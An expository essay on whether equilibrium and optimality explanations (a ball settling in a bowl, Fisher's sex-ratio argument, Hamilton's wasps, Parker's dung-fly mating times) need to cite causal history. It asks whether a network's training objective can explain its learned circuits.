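# Optimality and equilibrium explanations that leave out causal history, and whether a loss function can explain a network's circuits

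## Explaining an outcome with and without its history

An equilibrium explanation accounts for an outcome by showing that many different starting points and routes would have led to it. The standard example is a ball released at the rim of a bowl, which rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the bottom. One could explain why it rests there by tracing its path from the point of release. An equilibrium explanation instead uses the bowl's shape, gravity and friction to show that the ball would have come to rest there from any point on the rim.

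Biologists and economists often explain an outcome by showing that it is an equilibrium, without tracing its history. They also use optimality models, which derive the best option from a set of options, a quantity to optimize and some constraints. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether such explanations work by citing causes. The argument now applies to neural networks too, because researchers sometimes try to derive what a trained network contains from the task it learned, without looking at how it learned it.

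### What the shape of the bowl explains

The bowl's shape can explain where the ball lies without tracing the ball's route. A moving ball has energy from its motion and its height, and friction drains the total for as long as the ball moves. The total cannot fall forever, because the ball cannot get below the bottom of the bowl, so the ball must eventually stop. It can stay at rest only where the surface is level, because anywhere else gravity pulls it down the slope. A plain round bowl is level only at the bottom, so the ball comes to rest there. This argument assumes nothing about the ball's start except that it was inside the bowl and moving too slowly to fly out.

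An equilibrium is a state in which a system stays if nothing disturbs it. It is stable if the system returns after a small push. Jeffery (2003), in *Mechanical stability illustrated*, contrasts a ball in a valley, which is stable, with the unstable case, in which any small disturbance starts the ball rolling away and only some new process could bring it back. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which the system ends there. For a ball in a plain bowl, the basin is the whole inside of the bowl.

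If a ridge divides the bowl's floor into two hollows, and the bowl is filled with syrup so that the ball creeps downhill without overshooting, each hollow has its own basin. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* describes the difference between the one-hollow and two-hollow cases as the difference between global and local equilibria. With a global equilibrium, the explainer needs to say almost nothing about where the system began. With a local one, the explainer has to give a range of starting points, and the narrower that range is, the more of the system's history the explanation includes.

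This explanation depends on friction. Without it, the bottom of the bowl would still be the lowest point, but the ball would never stop there. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, makes the corresponding point about optimality models in biology: showing that a trait is the best available does not explain why a population has it. The biologist also needs some reason to expect the population to arrive at the best trait.

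### The causal requirement

For decades the leading account of scientific explanation did not require explanations to cite causes. Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to derive it from laws and particular facts, so that anyone who knew them could have expected it. But a fact can sometimes be derived from something that does not explain it. Birch (2008), in *“Because” without “Cause”*, retells a standard counterexample. One can derive the length of an upright stick's shadow from the length of the stick, the position of the sun and some trigonometry, and this seems to explain the shadow. One can just as well derive the length of the stick from the shadow, but nobody thinks that the shadow explains the stick. Similarly, one can work out which way the bowl tilts from where the ball lies, but the ball does not explain the tilt.

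The popular remedy was to require explanations to cite causes. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in *Causal Explanation* that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history." The causal history is the particular sequence of events and states that led to the outcome, and it is enormous. The history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, as well as the driver's upbringing and his grandmother's birth. Lewis requires an explainer to give only some of this history, since nobody ever gives all of it.

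Lewis counted many kinds of information as causal explanation. An explainer may name a cause, trace a chain of causes, or describe only the general character of the process. One of his examples is the information that a process is a case of underdamped negative feedback, which someone may have reason to believe without knowing what does the damping. That fits the ball rather well, because the ball overshoots the bottom, gets pulled back, and overshoots by less each time. So on Lewis's view, the argument from the shape is an abstract causal explanation.

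Lewis also discussed a case that looks much less causal. A beam of light enters a block of uneven glass at A, passes through C, and leaves at B. The proposed explanation for its passing through C is that C lies on the path from A to B that takes the least time, and light follows such paths. But the glass between C and B plays no part in getting the light to C. Lewis doubted that this explains anything. If it does, he argued, that is because the listener already knows that the bending at each point depends on the glass around that point, and can guess that the least-time principle follows from laws about the bending. A listener with that background learns something about the causes, but one without it may learn nothing about them.

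Lewis's third move is harder to accept. A collapsing star stops collapsing because the laws of physics allow no denser state. Lewis assumed that nothing pushed back against the collapse, and replied that this explanation still gives information about the causal history, namely that the stopping had no causes beyond those of the collapse. He may be right, but if reporting an absence of causes is enough, then requiring explanations to give information about causal history rules out very little.

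On Wesley Salmon's stricter account, as Pendergraft presents it, an explainer has to supply some of the actual causal processes, and interactions between them, that brought the event about. The argument from the shape of the bowl fails this test because it covers every route the ball might have taken without identifying the one it took. Pendergraft concludes that an explanation need only give information about the causal factors that influenced whether the event occurred. The bowl's shape, gravity and friction all qualify. He keeps this causal requirement because an equilibrium explanation with no information about the forces at work would amount to the claim that the system somehow reaches equilibrium, which is hardly an explanation.

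### Woodward's demand

James Woodward holds that an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. In *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, Woodward (2025) requires that there be true statements saying that if some factor X had been different in a certain way, the outcome E would have been different. Such a factor is a difference-maker for E. This requirement is weaker than Salmon's because an explainer can meet it without tracing any process. Woodward also allows that some non-causal explanations meet it.

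The bowl makes a difference to where the ball comes to rest. If the bowl is part of a sphere with a radius of 20 centimetres, tilting it by 10 degrees moves the resting place about three and a half centimetres along the surface. Painting the ball red doesn't change where it rests, and neither does releasing it from the east side of the rim instead of the north. So the release point is part of the causal history of the ball's lying there, but it makes no difference to where the ball lies. It would make a difference if the ridge were pressed into the bowl.

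Woodward's condition also deals with the stick and the shadow, provided that "had been different" means a change made from outside that could affect the outcome only through the factor in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* calls such a change an intervention and describes it as an unconfounded experimental manipulation. Cutting the stick shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the stick's length.

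### Three questions about one ball

Much of the disagreement over whether history matters comes from people answering different questions about the same ball. The fact to be explained, called the explanandum, needs to be stated exactly enough to show which alternatives it excludes. "Why is the ball at the bottom?" is too vague because it could mean why this ball ended up there, why balls in this bowl generally do, or how this ball got there.

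The explanation of why a particular ball ended where it did depends on the alternative in question. Lewis observed that someone who asks why one thing happened "rather than" another wants the part of the causal history that would have been missing had the other thing happened. He visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him. His fondness for good philosophy and plenty of trains was also among the causes, but it would have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford as well. Similarly, the slope, gravity and friction explain why the ball lies at the bottom of the bowl rather than halfway up the wall. If the bowl has two hollows, they don't explain why the ball lies in the right one rather than the left, because they would have been the same had it gone left. The explanation is a very small piece of history, namely that the hand let go of the ball to the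 right of the ridge.

How much of the outcome the history explains depends on how precise the question is. Real balls stick a little, so one may stop two millimetres north of the bowl's true bottom. The bowl's shape explains why the ball lies within half a centimetre of the bottom, and the ball's last swing explains why it lies two millimetres to the north.

Chance makes this question harder. Suppose someone repeatedly balances the ball on the ridge, and it goes left half the time. The bowl's symmetry may explain why the probability is one-half. Woodward denies that it also explains why the ball went left on a particular trial, because explaining the probability of an outcome, however high, does not thereby explain the outcome. Lewis was more permissive and thought that even a chance event has a causal history that one can report. A draught that tipped the ball would explain why it went left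 rather than right, but Lewis agreed that nothing explains this if the direction was truly a matter of chance.

The argument from the bowl's shape works best when the question is why balls in this bowl generally end at the bottom. A film of one ball's descent is nearly useless here, since it doesn't show which parts of the descent mattered. Lewis extended his account to this sort of question. On his view, we explain a kind of event by giving information about what the causal histories of such events have in common, and he noted that the last stretches of those histories may be much alike however much the earlier ones differ. All the balls in the plain bowl lose energy and settle, but their histories share little else.

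Only the history can explain how this ball got there. The shape alone does not determine whether the ball crossed the middle four times or nine. One could compute the number from the release point and the friction, but that is another way of tracing the ball's route.

In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, Potochnik treats it as normal in science for a single event to have several distinct explanations, and argues that the causal facts alone do not settle what an explanation should be like. The ball supports this view, since all three answers about it can be true together and none is an incomplete version of another.

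### A network and its training

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or codes for the words of a sentence. The network multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights, sums the results, passes the sums through a fixed nonlinear function, and repeats this layer after layer to produce an output. A toy network may have a few thousand weights, and large language models have many billions. The designers fix the architecture, meaning the number of weights and how they connect, and training finds the values of the weights.

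A loss function assigns a single number to any setting of a network's weights, lower for better outputs. For a network that predicts the next word, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next word, averaged over the data. The loss on a single word is 0.69 if the network gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Designers often add a penalty on large weights. The loss function, together with the data and any such penalty, is the training objective for that architecture.

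Gradient descent lowers the objective by small steps:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t))

Here w(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, L for the objective, ∇L for its gradient (the direction in which L rises fastest) and η for the step size. In practice each step uses a small random sample of the data, which adds randomness to the path. A random number generator sets the initial weights, w(0), because units in the same layer that started with identical weights would normally receive identical updates and stay identical. The training trajectory is the whole sequence of weights from w(0) to the finished network.

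Training a network is like letting the ball settle in the bowl. The weights correspond to the ball's position and the objective to its height, and gradient descent moves the weights much as the ball creeps through syrup. But with millions of weights, the surface may have many low points instead of one, and training often stops before the weights settle in any of them.

A circuit is a part of a trained network whose weights together carry out an identifiable computation. In a language model, a few components may find the last place where the current word occurred and copy forward the word that followed it. Such a circuit explains why the model continues repeated phrases correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon distinguished this "constitutive" kind of explanation from the "etiological" kind, which traces how a thing came to be. Why the network has that circuit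 is a further question, and at first sight a question about history.

Suppose, though, that someone derives from the training objective and the architecture which internal computation a network that does well must contain, then finds it in a trained network without having followed any step of training. Does the derivation explain the circuit? Hempel's account would count it as an explanation almost by definition, but the example of the stick and the shadow shows that a derivation can fail to explain. On Lewis's account, the case looks like the light in the glass, and the derivation explains the circuit if its reader can supply the link between a low objective and the steps that produced it. Salmon would want to see some of those steps, and Woodward would want to know how the circuit would change if the data or the penalty changed.

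The derivation cannot explain how the circuit formed. It may explain why this network has the circuit, or why networks trained on this objective generally do, but that depends on what share of random starting points lead training to a network with that circuit. This share cannot be worked out from the objective alone.

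## Equilibrium explanation: Sober on the 1:1 sex ratio

The philosophical debate about equilibrium explanations began with the question of why humans and many other species have about as many males as females. In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher answered it without describing the history of any of these species. In *Equilibrium explanation* (1983), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Fisher's explanation is good even though it does not cite the causes of the ratio.

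### Why parents gain by having the rarer sex

Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have the same total number of children as the females. When males are scarce, the average male therefore has more children than the average female.

Suppose a generation of 400 males and 600 females has 1,200 children, so the average male has three and the average female has two. A mother with ten sons in that generation can expect 30 grandchildren, and one with ten daughters can expect 20. A mother with the typical mix of four sons and six daughters can expect 24, and one with five of each can expect 25. If the tendency to have more sons runs in families, it will spread, and males will become less scarce. When females are scarce, a tendency to have daughters spreads for the same reason. The advantage disappears only when the two sexes are equally common.

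When the population has equal numbers of males and females, a mother of ten sons can expect as many grandchildren as a mother of ten daughters, so the equilibrium is a balance across the population and not within each family. Natural selection, the spread of inherited tendencies that leave more descendants, acts on the mix of sons and daughters only when the population has moved away from equal numbers.

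In *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, Sober credits this argument to Carl Düsing, who published it in 1884. Darwin had offered a similar one in 1871, but on Sober's reading it depended on monogamy. If each animal pairs with a single partner, surplus males go without mates, and parents do better by having daughters. Darwin withdrew the argument three years later without giving his reasons. Sober points out that he had a good reason to, since he knew that gorillas, chimpanzees and baboons are not monogamous. Düsing's argument doesn't depend on monogamy because it uses only averages. If one male in ten fathers all the children in the example above, the other nine have none, but the average male still has three. A parent then takes a greater risk with a son than with a daughter, but can expect more grandchildren from him on average.

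### Equal spending

Fisher added that sons and daughters may not cost their parents the same amount. Suppose that each mother has a budget T of food and effort to spend on offspring until they can live independently, and that she spends a share p of it on sons. A son costs C_son and a daughter costs C_daughter, so she has pT/C_son sons and (1 − p)T/C_daughter daughters. If the whole generation contains m sons and f daughters, who go on to have N children, her expected number of grandchildren is

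(N/m) × pT/C_son + (N/f) × (1 − p)T/C_daughter

Now suppose that one unusual mother spends a share q on sons instead. A single mother hardly affects m, f or N, so subtracting the typical mother's total from hers gives her advantage:

NT × [1/(m × C_son) − 1/(f × C_daughter)] × (q − p)

The quantity m × C_son is what the whole population spends on sons, and f × C_daughter is what it spends on daughters. If the population spends less on sons, the expression in square brackets is positive, and a mother gains by spending more on sons than the others do. If the population spends more on sons, she gains by spending less on them. No mother can gain by spending differently only when

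m × C_son = f × C_daughter

So Fisher's equilibrium is equal spending on the two sexes, which means equal numbers only if sons and daughters cost the same. Rearranging gives the share of sons:

m/(m + f) = C_daughter/(C_son + C_daughter)

The resources needed to raise a daughter are in the numerator because the more each daughter needs, the fewer daughters parents can raise with the same resources. If a son needs twice as much as a daughter, the share of sons is 1/(2 + 1), or one third. A population with 100 sons and 200 daughters then devotes the same total resources to each sex. The average son has twice as many children as the average daughter, which exactly makes up for the extra resources he needs.

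This result applies to offspring at the end of parental care. Skow (2017) says in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation* that in 1983 Sober wanted to explain the ratio among adult humans. But Sober notes in his later paper that deaths between independence and adulthood don't affect Fisher's equilibrium. If half the young males die after leaving their parents and before breeding, the survivors have twice as many children each, so the average son still gives his mother as many grandchildren as before. The adult ratio could then be one male to two females without selection favoring parents who have more sons. Fisher's argument therefore explains an even adult ratio only when combined with the fact that young males and females die at similar rates.

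In 1710 John Arbuthnot found that London's christening records listed more boys than girls in each of 82 years, and took this as evidence of divine providence. Nicolas Bernoulli replied that the figures were what one would expect if each birth had an 18 in 35 chance of being a boy. Sober separates two questions that Arbuthnot treated as one. Bernoulli's chance explains why a given year has slightly more boys, but not why human reproduction gives boys that chance. Fisher's kind of argument is an answer to the second question.

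### What happens when the conditions change

Fisher's derivation assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton dropped this assumption. He considered parasitic wasps whose females lay their eggs inside a host insect. The young hatch and mate with each other, and the females then fly off to find new hosts. If only one mother laid eggs in the host, her sons compete with each other to mate with their sisters, so she does best by having just enough sons to fertilize all her daughters.

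Suppose instead that n mothers share the host and lay the same number of eggs. One of them makes a share x of her offspring male, and the rest make a share y male. Her descendants come partly through her daughters and partly through the females that her sons fertilize, so her success is proportional to

(1 − x) + [x/(x + (n − 1)y)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − y)]

The equilibrium is the value of y at which no mother gains by choosing a different x. Setting the slope with respect to x to zero and then putting x equal to y gives

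share of sons = (n − 1)/2n

This assumes that mothers and fathers contribute equally to each offspring's inheritance. The formula gives a proportion of sons of one quarter for two mothers and 45 percent for ten, and it approaches Fisher's one half as n grows. For a single mother it gives zero, which in practice means the fewest sons needed to fertilize her daughters.

Suppose two mothers each lay 20 eggs in the same host, and all their daughters mate before leaving it. A mother's score is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with. If both mothers have ten sons and ten daughters, each scores 10 + 10 = 20. If one switches to five sons and 15 daughters, she has a third of the sons, who mate with a third of the 25 females, so she scores 15 + 25/3, or about 23. If both switch, each scores 15 + 15 = 30. Neither can then gain by changing alone, because having four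 or six sons would lower her score to about 29.8.

Sober describes this equilibrium as a compromise between two kinds of selection. He imagines some mothers with five sons and five daughters, and others with one son and nine daughters. Two mothers with nine daughters each leave 180 grandchildren between them, while two with five daughters each leave only 100, so selection between groups favours daughters. But when two mothers of different kinds share a host, the one with five sons does better, because her sons outnumber the other mother's son five to one.

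These variations show that Fisher's explanation meets Woodward's requirement that an explanation show what would have happened had things been different. The equilibrium would change if sons required more parental investment or if mating were confined to small groups, but not if the sex ratio in the year 1000 had been different. Pendergraft reports that Woodward would count the explanation as causal because it meets this requirement.

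### Sober's argument

Sober had a stricter idea of causal explanation in mind. His argument, as Skow and Pendergraft quote it, comes to this:

1. A causal explanation of an event shows how the event actually came about. For a sex ratio, it would describe an earlier state of the population and the forces that moved the population to its present state.
2. Fisher's explanation shows instead that the population would have reached 1:1 "regardless of which of a variety of causal scenarios actually transpired."
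3. Joining all those scenarios with "or" does not produce a cause.
4. Fisher's explanation does explain the ratio.
5. Therefore some explanations of events are not causal.

Almost nobody denies that Fisher explained something. Sober's claim that "causality abhors an ineliminable disjunction" also seems right. If we know only that either males were once too common and selection favoured daughters, or females were once too common and selection favoured sons, we don't know which happened. So Sober's critics have mostly attacked the idea that a causal explanation must identify the actual route to the 1:1 ratio, or the idea that Fisher's explanation leaves that route undescribed.

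### Strevens's reply and Rice's answer

Michael Strevens, in his 2008 book *Depth*, denies that an equilibrium explanation ignores the actual process. As Pendergraft quotes him, the explanation of why a ball comes to rest at the bottom of a basin describes the ball's actual descent, but "at an extremely abstract level", so every other possible descent fits the description too. The explanation of the sex ratio is abstract in the same way. Whatever happened in the population's past, the sex in which parents were investing less gave a better return in grandchildren, so parents who favoured it left more grandchildren and the imbalance shrank.

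Strevens thinks the explanation is better for leaving out the rest, because the rest made no difference. Pendergraft supports this with an example from Alan Garfinkel. Suppose a fox eats a rabbit in a wood full of foxes. The number of foxes explains the rabbit's death better than that fox's movements that morning do, because another fox would probably have eaten the rabbit if that one hadn't.

Sober could answer that a description that fits every route to equal numbers doesn't identify the route the population took. Someone given only that description still doesn't know whether there used to be too many males or too many females. That is true, but it shows only that Fisher left one question about the past unanswered, not that he described nothing about the past.

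A variation on the ball example suggests that Strevens is right about this. Suppose someone places the ball at the bottom of the bowl by hand. The ball would have reached the bottom from anywhere on the rim, so the argument from the bowl's shape still holds. But the shape now explains only why the ball stays at the bottom, not how it got there, since someone put it there. Similarly, suppose a species had always had equal numbers of males and females because of the way its chromosomes divide, and its parents had never differed in their tendency to have sons. Selection for the rarer sex would never have acted in that species, so Fisher's argument would not explain how its even ratio arose. The variety of scenarios that Sober mentions therefore has a limit, because the explanation works only if selection actually produced the ratio, and that is information about causes.

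Rice has a different objection to Strevens. He argues that many optimality models give highly idealized equilibrium explanations that do not accurately represent the causes at work. An idealization is a deliberately false assumption. A description of an infinite population is false of every real population, so it can't be an abstract description of what happened in one, unlike a vague but true description that omits which fox ate the rabbit. If such a model still explains the outcome, it doesn't do so by correctly describing the actual process.

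This objection has limited force in Fisher's case. The derivation falsely assumes that each mother has exactly her expected number of grandchildren and that one unusual mother has no effect on the population. But its main step, that the rarer sex has more children per head, is true of any real population in which every child has one father and one mother. Strevens can say that this step describes the process and that the false assumptions only make the algebra easier. Rice's objection has more force against models from which nobody can separate out a true part like this.

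### Skow on reasons and the reasons behind them

Skow defends the view that the reasons why an event happened are its causes. He thinks the sex ratio looks like a counterexample only because people confuse a reason why something happened with a reason why that reason is a reason. In one of his examples, Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches the rock. Joan's catch is a reason why the window is intact only because Jill threw the rock, but Jill's throw is clearly not itself a reason why the window is intact.

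According to Skow, the population has a 1:1 sex ratio now because it was never all male or all female in the past. He counts this as a cause, and thinks Sober went wrong by considering only exact past ratios as possible causes. Fisher's argument explains why having avoided those extremes is a reason for the present ratio. It shows that, for each year in the distant past, if the population had been anything other than all male or all female, the ratio would still be 1:1 today. These conditional facts are not causes, but they aren't counterexamples to Skow's theory because, on his view, they aren't reasons why the ratio is 1:1 either.

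Skow then has to explain why everyone took Fisher to have answered the question. He argues that a good response to a question need not answer it. If Sally asks whether Caleb is coming to the party, "He's sick" is a good response, though the answer is "no". Fisher's response was good because nobody would believe, without hearing why, that avoiding the extremes led to a 1:1 ratio.

Skow gives no direct argument that laws of nature are not reasons why events happen, a weakness he admits, and he puts the burden of proof on people who think they are. Sober could say the same about Fisher's conditional facts. Fisher discovered those facts, whereas everybody already knew that there had always been some men and some women.

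A worse problem is that avoiding the extremes explains why there is a 1:1 ratio rather than no population at all, but not why the ratio is 1:1 rather than one male to two females. A species whose sons took twice as many resources to raise as its daughters would have avoided the extremes too, and ended up with one third sons. Which of these ratios evolves depends on the resources needed to raise sons and daughters and on the pattern of mating. Skow could count these as causes as well. He already holds that the oxygen in a room is both a reason why a match lit and a reason why striking it was a reason why it lit. That would save his theory, but his answer about the sex ratio would then need to include much more of Fisher's explanation.

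### Pendergraft's revision, and what is left of Sober's claim

Pendergraft proposed his weaker causal requirement in reply to Sober. It requires only that an explanation give information about causal factors. He thinks Sober reached a stronger conclusion by failing to distinguish two kinds of ignorance. Sober wrote that when a population would reach equilibrium from almost any start, one can explain the outcome while knowing little about the starting conditions or the forces at work. Pendergraft points out that someone can know little about one of these and still know about the other.

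A biologist who uses Fisher's argument needs to know almost nothing about where the population began, but she must know how selection acts at each ratio. In the example with 400 males and 600 females, she knows that selection favours sons because a son brings three grandchildren and a daughter two.

Sober might reply that Pendergraft has made the requirement too easy to meet. Pendergraft says his view resembles Hempel's, which also relied on laws, but Pendergraft's laws must contain causal information, and it isn't obvious how much. He also acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether natural selection is a force. But births, matings and the rearing of young are causal processes either way, and Fisher's argument depends on facts about them.

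Sober seems to have moved towards his critics' position. Pendergraft reports that Sober acknowledged in correspondence that his example points towards a causal reading. In his later paper on sex ratios, Sober calls mating patterns "positive causal factors" and compares their effect on the sex ratio to the effect of smoking on cancer. Random mating raises the probability of equal investment in sons and daughters, and inbreeding raises the probability of an excess of females. In *Optimality Explanations*, Rice lists papers that Sober co-wrote in the 1990s and in 2002 among those that treat optimality explanations as "censored" causal explanations.

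Sober was right that one can explain an outcome without knowing the sequence of events that led to it. This refutes Salmon's requirement that an explainer supply some of the actual processes. But the explanation may still be causal, and the case of the ball set down by hand is a good reason to think it is.

### When an equilibrium explanation applies

Potochnik holds that an equilibrium explanation indicates both the features that determine where the equilibrium is and the features that allowed the system to reach it. Her example is a cup of coffee that is at the temperature of her office because it has sat there for hours. The office temperature alone wouldn't explain the temperature of freshly poured coffee.

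The equilibrium has to be stable. Sober illustrated this with a population in which some animals have trait A and the rest have trait B, and each trait does better when it is rare. At some mix of the two, neither has an advantage, and a population that drifts away from this mix returns to it. If each trait does better when it is common, there is still a mix at which neither has an advantage, but a small drift in either direction grows until one trait has taken over. Showing that neither trait has an advantage at a certain mix therefore doesn't explain why a population is at that mix.

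The basin of attraction also has to be wide, or the explanation will need much of the history it was meant to leave out. Fisher's basin includes every ratio except the two extremes, from which no population recovers. But as *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* points out, Fisher's model also requires parents to differ from the start in their mix of sons and daughters. If they all had the same inherited tendency, selection would have no variation to act on, and the ratio would stay where it was.

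The population also needs enough time, and how much it needs depends on how precisely one states the fact to be explained. Suppose that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise and that 40 percent of the population is male. A mother with equal numbers of sons and daughters can expect about 4 percent more grandchildren than the typical mother. When 49 percent of the population is male, her advantage is only about 0.04 percent. (If s is the share of males, her expected number is 1/(4s(1 − s)) times the typical mother's.) Selection may therefore bring a population close to equal numbers fairly quickly but take far longer over the last percentage point. In a small population, luck in who survives and breeds can easily outweigh an advantage of 0.04 percent. Fisher's argument explains well why a ratio is near 1:1, but it can't explain why 49.7 percent of a particular population is male.

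Finally, the conditions have to stay stable long enough for the population to reach equilibrium. If raising a son came to take twice the resources of raising a daughter, the equilibrium would move from one half sons to one third, and the population would take many generations to get there. If these requirements kept changing faster than selection could adjust the ratio, the present ratio would depend on what they had been and for how long, and the explanation would have to include that history. Fisher's model cannot show whether this has happened because, as *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* notes, such a model shows only what follows if certain conditions hold. A biologist who uses it to explain the ratio in a real population can ignore what the ratio was a thousand years ago, but she is assuming that the relative resources needed to raise sons and daughters haven't changed much since.

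## Optimality models: do they explain by citing causes?

Fisher worked out which mix of sons and daughters brings a parent the most grandchildren, so his argument is an optimality model as well as an equilibrium explanation. Biologists have built similar models to explain how far a bird walks between pauses to look for food and how long a fly spends mating. Many of these models contain more false assumptions than Fisher's, and philosophers disagree about whether such inaccurate models can explain a trait by citing its causes.

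### The parts of an optimality model

A lapwing feeds by walking a few paces, stopping, and scanning the ground for insects. If it walks only a little way, it mostly scans ground it has already searched. Walking further uses more energy, and once the bird has walked the full width of its field of view, everything it sees is new, so walking further brings no more benefit. The biologists Geoff Parker and John Maynard Smith used this case to show how optimality models work, and *Optimality Explanations* discusses it.

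The *strategy set* is the range of options, here every distance x that the bird might walk between scans. The *currency* is the quantity that measures how well a strategy does. Biologists would ideally use fitness, roughly the expected number of descendants, but they usually settle for something easier to measure, such as energy. The *optimization criterion* is the standard for ranking strategies, in this case the highest average net energy per move. The *objective function* gives the amount of the currency for each strategy:

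E(x) = B(x) − C(x)

B(x) is the average energy in the insects the bird finds after walking a distance x, and C(x) is the average energy it uses on the walk. The *constraints* are the fixed limits of the problem, such as the width of the bird's field of view. A *trade-off* is a relation in which getting more of one good means giving up some of another, as when the lapwing uses energy to reach fresh ground. The optimal distance is the one at which an extra step would use as much energy as it brought in.

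Sometimes the best strategy depends on what the rest of the population does, as with sex ratios. The modeller then looks for a stable equilibrium, which may not maximise anyone's currency. The two wasp mothers who share a host each score 30 at equilibrium, but each would score 38 if both had one son and 19 daughters.

The optimum alone doesn't explain why lapwings walk the distance they do. The biologist also needs what Rice calls optimization assumptions, which give a reason to expect the population to reach the optimum. For lapwings, these assumptions are that birds that take in more energy leave more offspring, that offspring inherit their parents' walking distance, and that nothing else, such as luck in a small population, outweighs the advantage. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, give the usual rationale that natural selection will overcome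 any genetic or developmental constraints on an important trait. This claim about evolution could be false even if the modeller has identified the optimum correctly.

### Parker's dung flies

Yellow dung flies gather on fresh cattle dung, where the females lay their eggs. A male seizes an arriving female, mates with her, and then stays mounted while she lays, to keep other males away. Parker wanted to explain why mating lasts 36 minutes on average.

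A female has nearly always mated before she arrives. When two males mate with the same female, the second fertilizes about 80 percent of the eggs, because his sperm displace the first male's. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken 2020) describes early experiments that interrupted mating flies. They showed that the longer a male mates, the more eggs he fertilizes, but each extra minute adds fewer eggs than the one before.

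Time spent mating is also time not spent finding the next female. Parker found that searching and guarding took a male 156 minutes on average, so if mating lasts c minutes, the whole cycle takes 156 + c. The strategy set is the possible values of c, and the currency is eggs fertilized per minute of the cycle. Parker recalls in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications* that males in his study population averaged 0.23 eggs a minute. If g(c) is the number of eggs a male fertilizes by mating for c minutes, he does best by maximizing

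R(c) = g(c)/(156 + c)

One can find the answer with a ruler. Draw g(c) as a curve that starts at zero and rises to the right, steeply at first and then levelling off. Mark a point on the horizontal axis 156 minutes to the left of zero. A straight line from that point to any point on the curve rises by g(c) over a distance of 156 + c, so its slope is the male's rate of fertilization. The best mating time is where the steepest line that still reaches the curve touches it, and that line is a tangent. (The male does his guarding after mating, but since the cycle repeats, the order makes no difference.)

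At the point where they touch, the curve and the line have the same slope:

g′(c) = g(c)/(156 + c)

The left side is the gain from one more minute with this female, and the right side is the average gain per minute over the whole cycle. The male should leave when the gain from staying falls below his average. Rice puts this point on Parker's curve at 41 minutes, while Simmons and colleagues give the prediction as 42.

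An invented curve gives the same optimum and makes the arithmetic easy to check. Suppose a male who mates for c minutes fertilizes a share 1 − exp(−kc) of the eggs, with k equal to 0.0635 per minute. The condition for the optimum becomes

exp(kc) − 1 = k(156 + c)

and at 41 minutes both sides are about 12.5.

| Mating time (minutes) | Share of eggs fertilized | Whole cycle (minutes) | Share of a clutch per hour |
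|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 166 | 17.0% |
| 20 | 72% | 176 | 24.5% |
| 36 | 90% | 192 | 28.1% |
| 41 | 93% | 197 | 28.2% |
| 60 | 98% | 216 | 27.2% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 256 | 23.4% |

Real flies are fairly close to this curve. *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem* (Charnov and Parker 1995) uses the same formula and puts kc at about 2.2 for males of any size, so the last male fertilizes about 89 percent of the eggs. For a mating of 36 minutes, k is then about 0.061 and the curve's optimum is 42 minutes.

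Whether 36 minutes is close enough to 41 depends on what the model is meant to explain. It gives a good reason why mating lasts about 40 minutes rather than ten or 100, but not why flies stop five minutes early. On the invented curve, a male who stops that early loses only about half a percent of his rate, so selection against doing so would be weak.

The choice of currency is also open to doubt. In Parker's model, males maximize eggs per minute over many cycles. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* models males as optimizing over a day instead, and the best mating time depends on how much sperm a male has left, how often he meets females and the time of day. Both are optimality models of the same behaviour, and only evidence about the flies can decide between them.

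### Potochnik on selection by itself

Parker's model contains nothing about genes. In *Philosophy of Biology*, Sober points out that Parker had no evidence of a gene for copulation time and that many evolutionary biologists took his model seriously anyway. Some biologists think models like his are stopgaps, to be dropped once someone works out the genetics.

Angela Potochnik disagreed in papers published in 2007 and 2010. As *Optimality Explanations* presents her view, an optimality model isolates one part of the causal process that produced a trait, which is the effect of the environment on fitness. For the flies, this is how their circumstances made some mating times more successful than others. Modelers leave out inheritance and development on purpose. Philosophers call this a censored causal explanation.

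Such an explanation can obviously omit too much, so Potochnik sets two conditions for an adequate one. Let E be the outcome, C all the causes that influence it, C_expl the causes in the explanation, and C_k any single cause. Then

Pr(E | C_expl) ≈ Pr(E | C)

Pr(E | C_expl) ≈ Pr(E | C_expl and C_k), for every C_k

The causes in the explanation must make the outcome about as probable as all the causes together make it, and adding any one omitted cause must barely change that probability. The second condition is needed because omitted causes can cancel each other out. Suppose selection alone makes it 90 percent likely that flies will mate for 30 to 50 minutes on average. Adding a genetic quirk that lengthens mating would cut the probability to 60 percent, but a predator that attacks mating pairs shortens mating again and brings the probability back to 90 percent. A model that cites only selection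 then meets the first condition by luck but fails the second.

Whether a model passes also depends on how precisely we state E. Parker's model might pass if E is an average between 30 and 50 minutes, but would surely fail if the range is 35 to 37.

Potochnik prefers, among adequate explanations that cite the causes someone is interested in, the one that applies to the most possible systems. A bird deciding when to leave a patch of berries faces much the same trade-off as a male dung fly deciding when to leave a female, and details of fly genetics would obscure this. She also cites a mathematical result by the biologists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman that evolution by natural selection tends in the long run to reach a local optimum under many kinds of genetic system. If so, adding genetics to an optimality model would often change its prediction very little.

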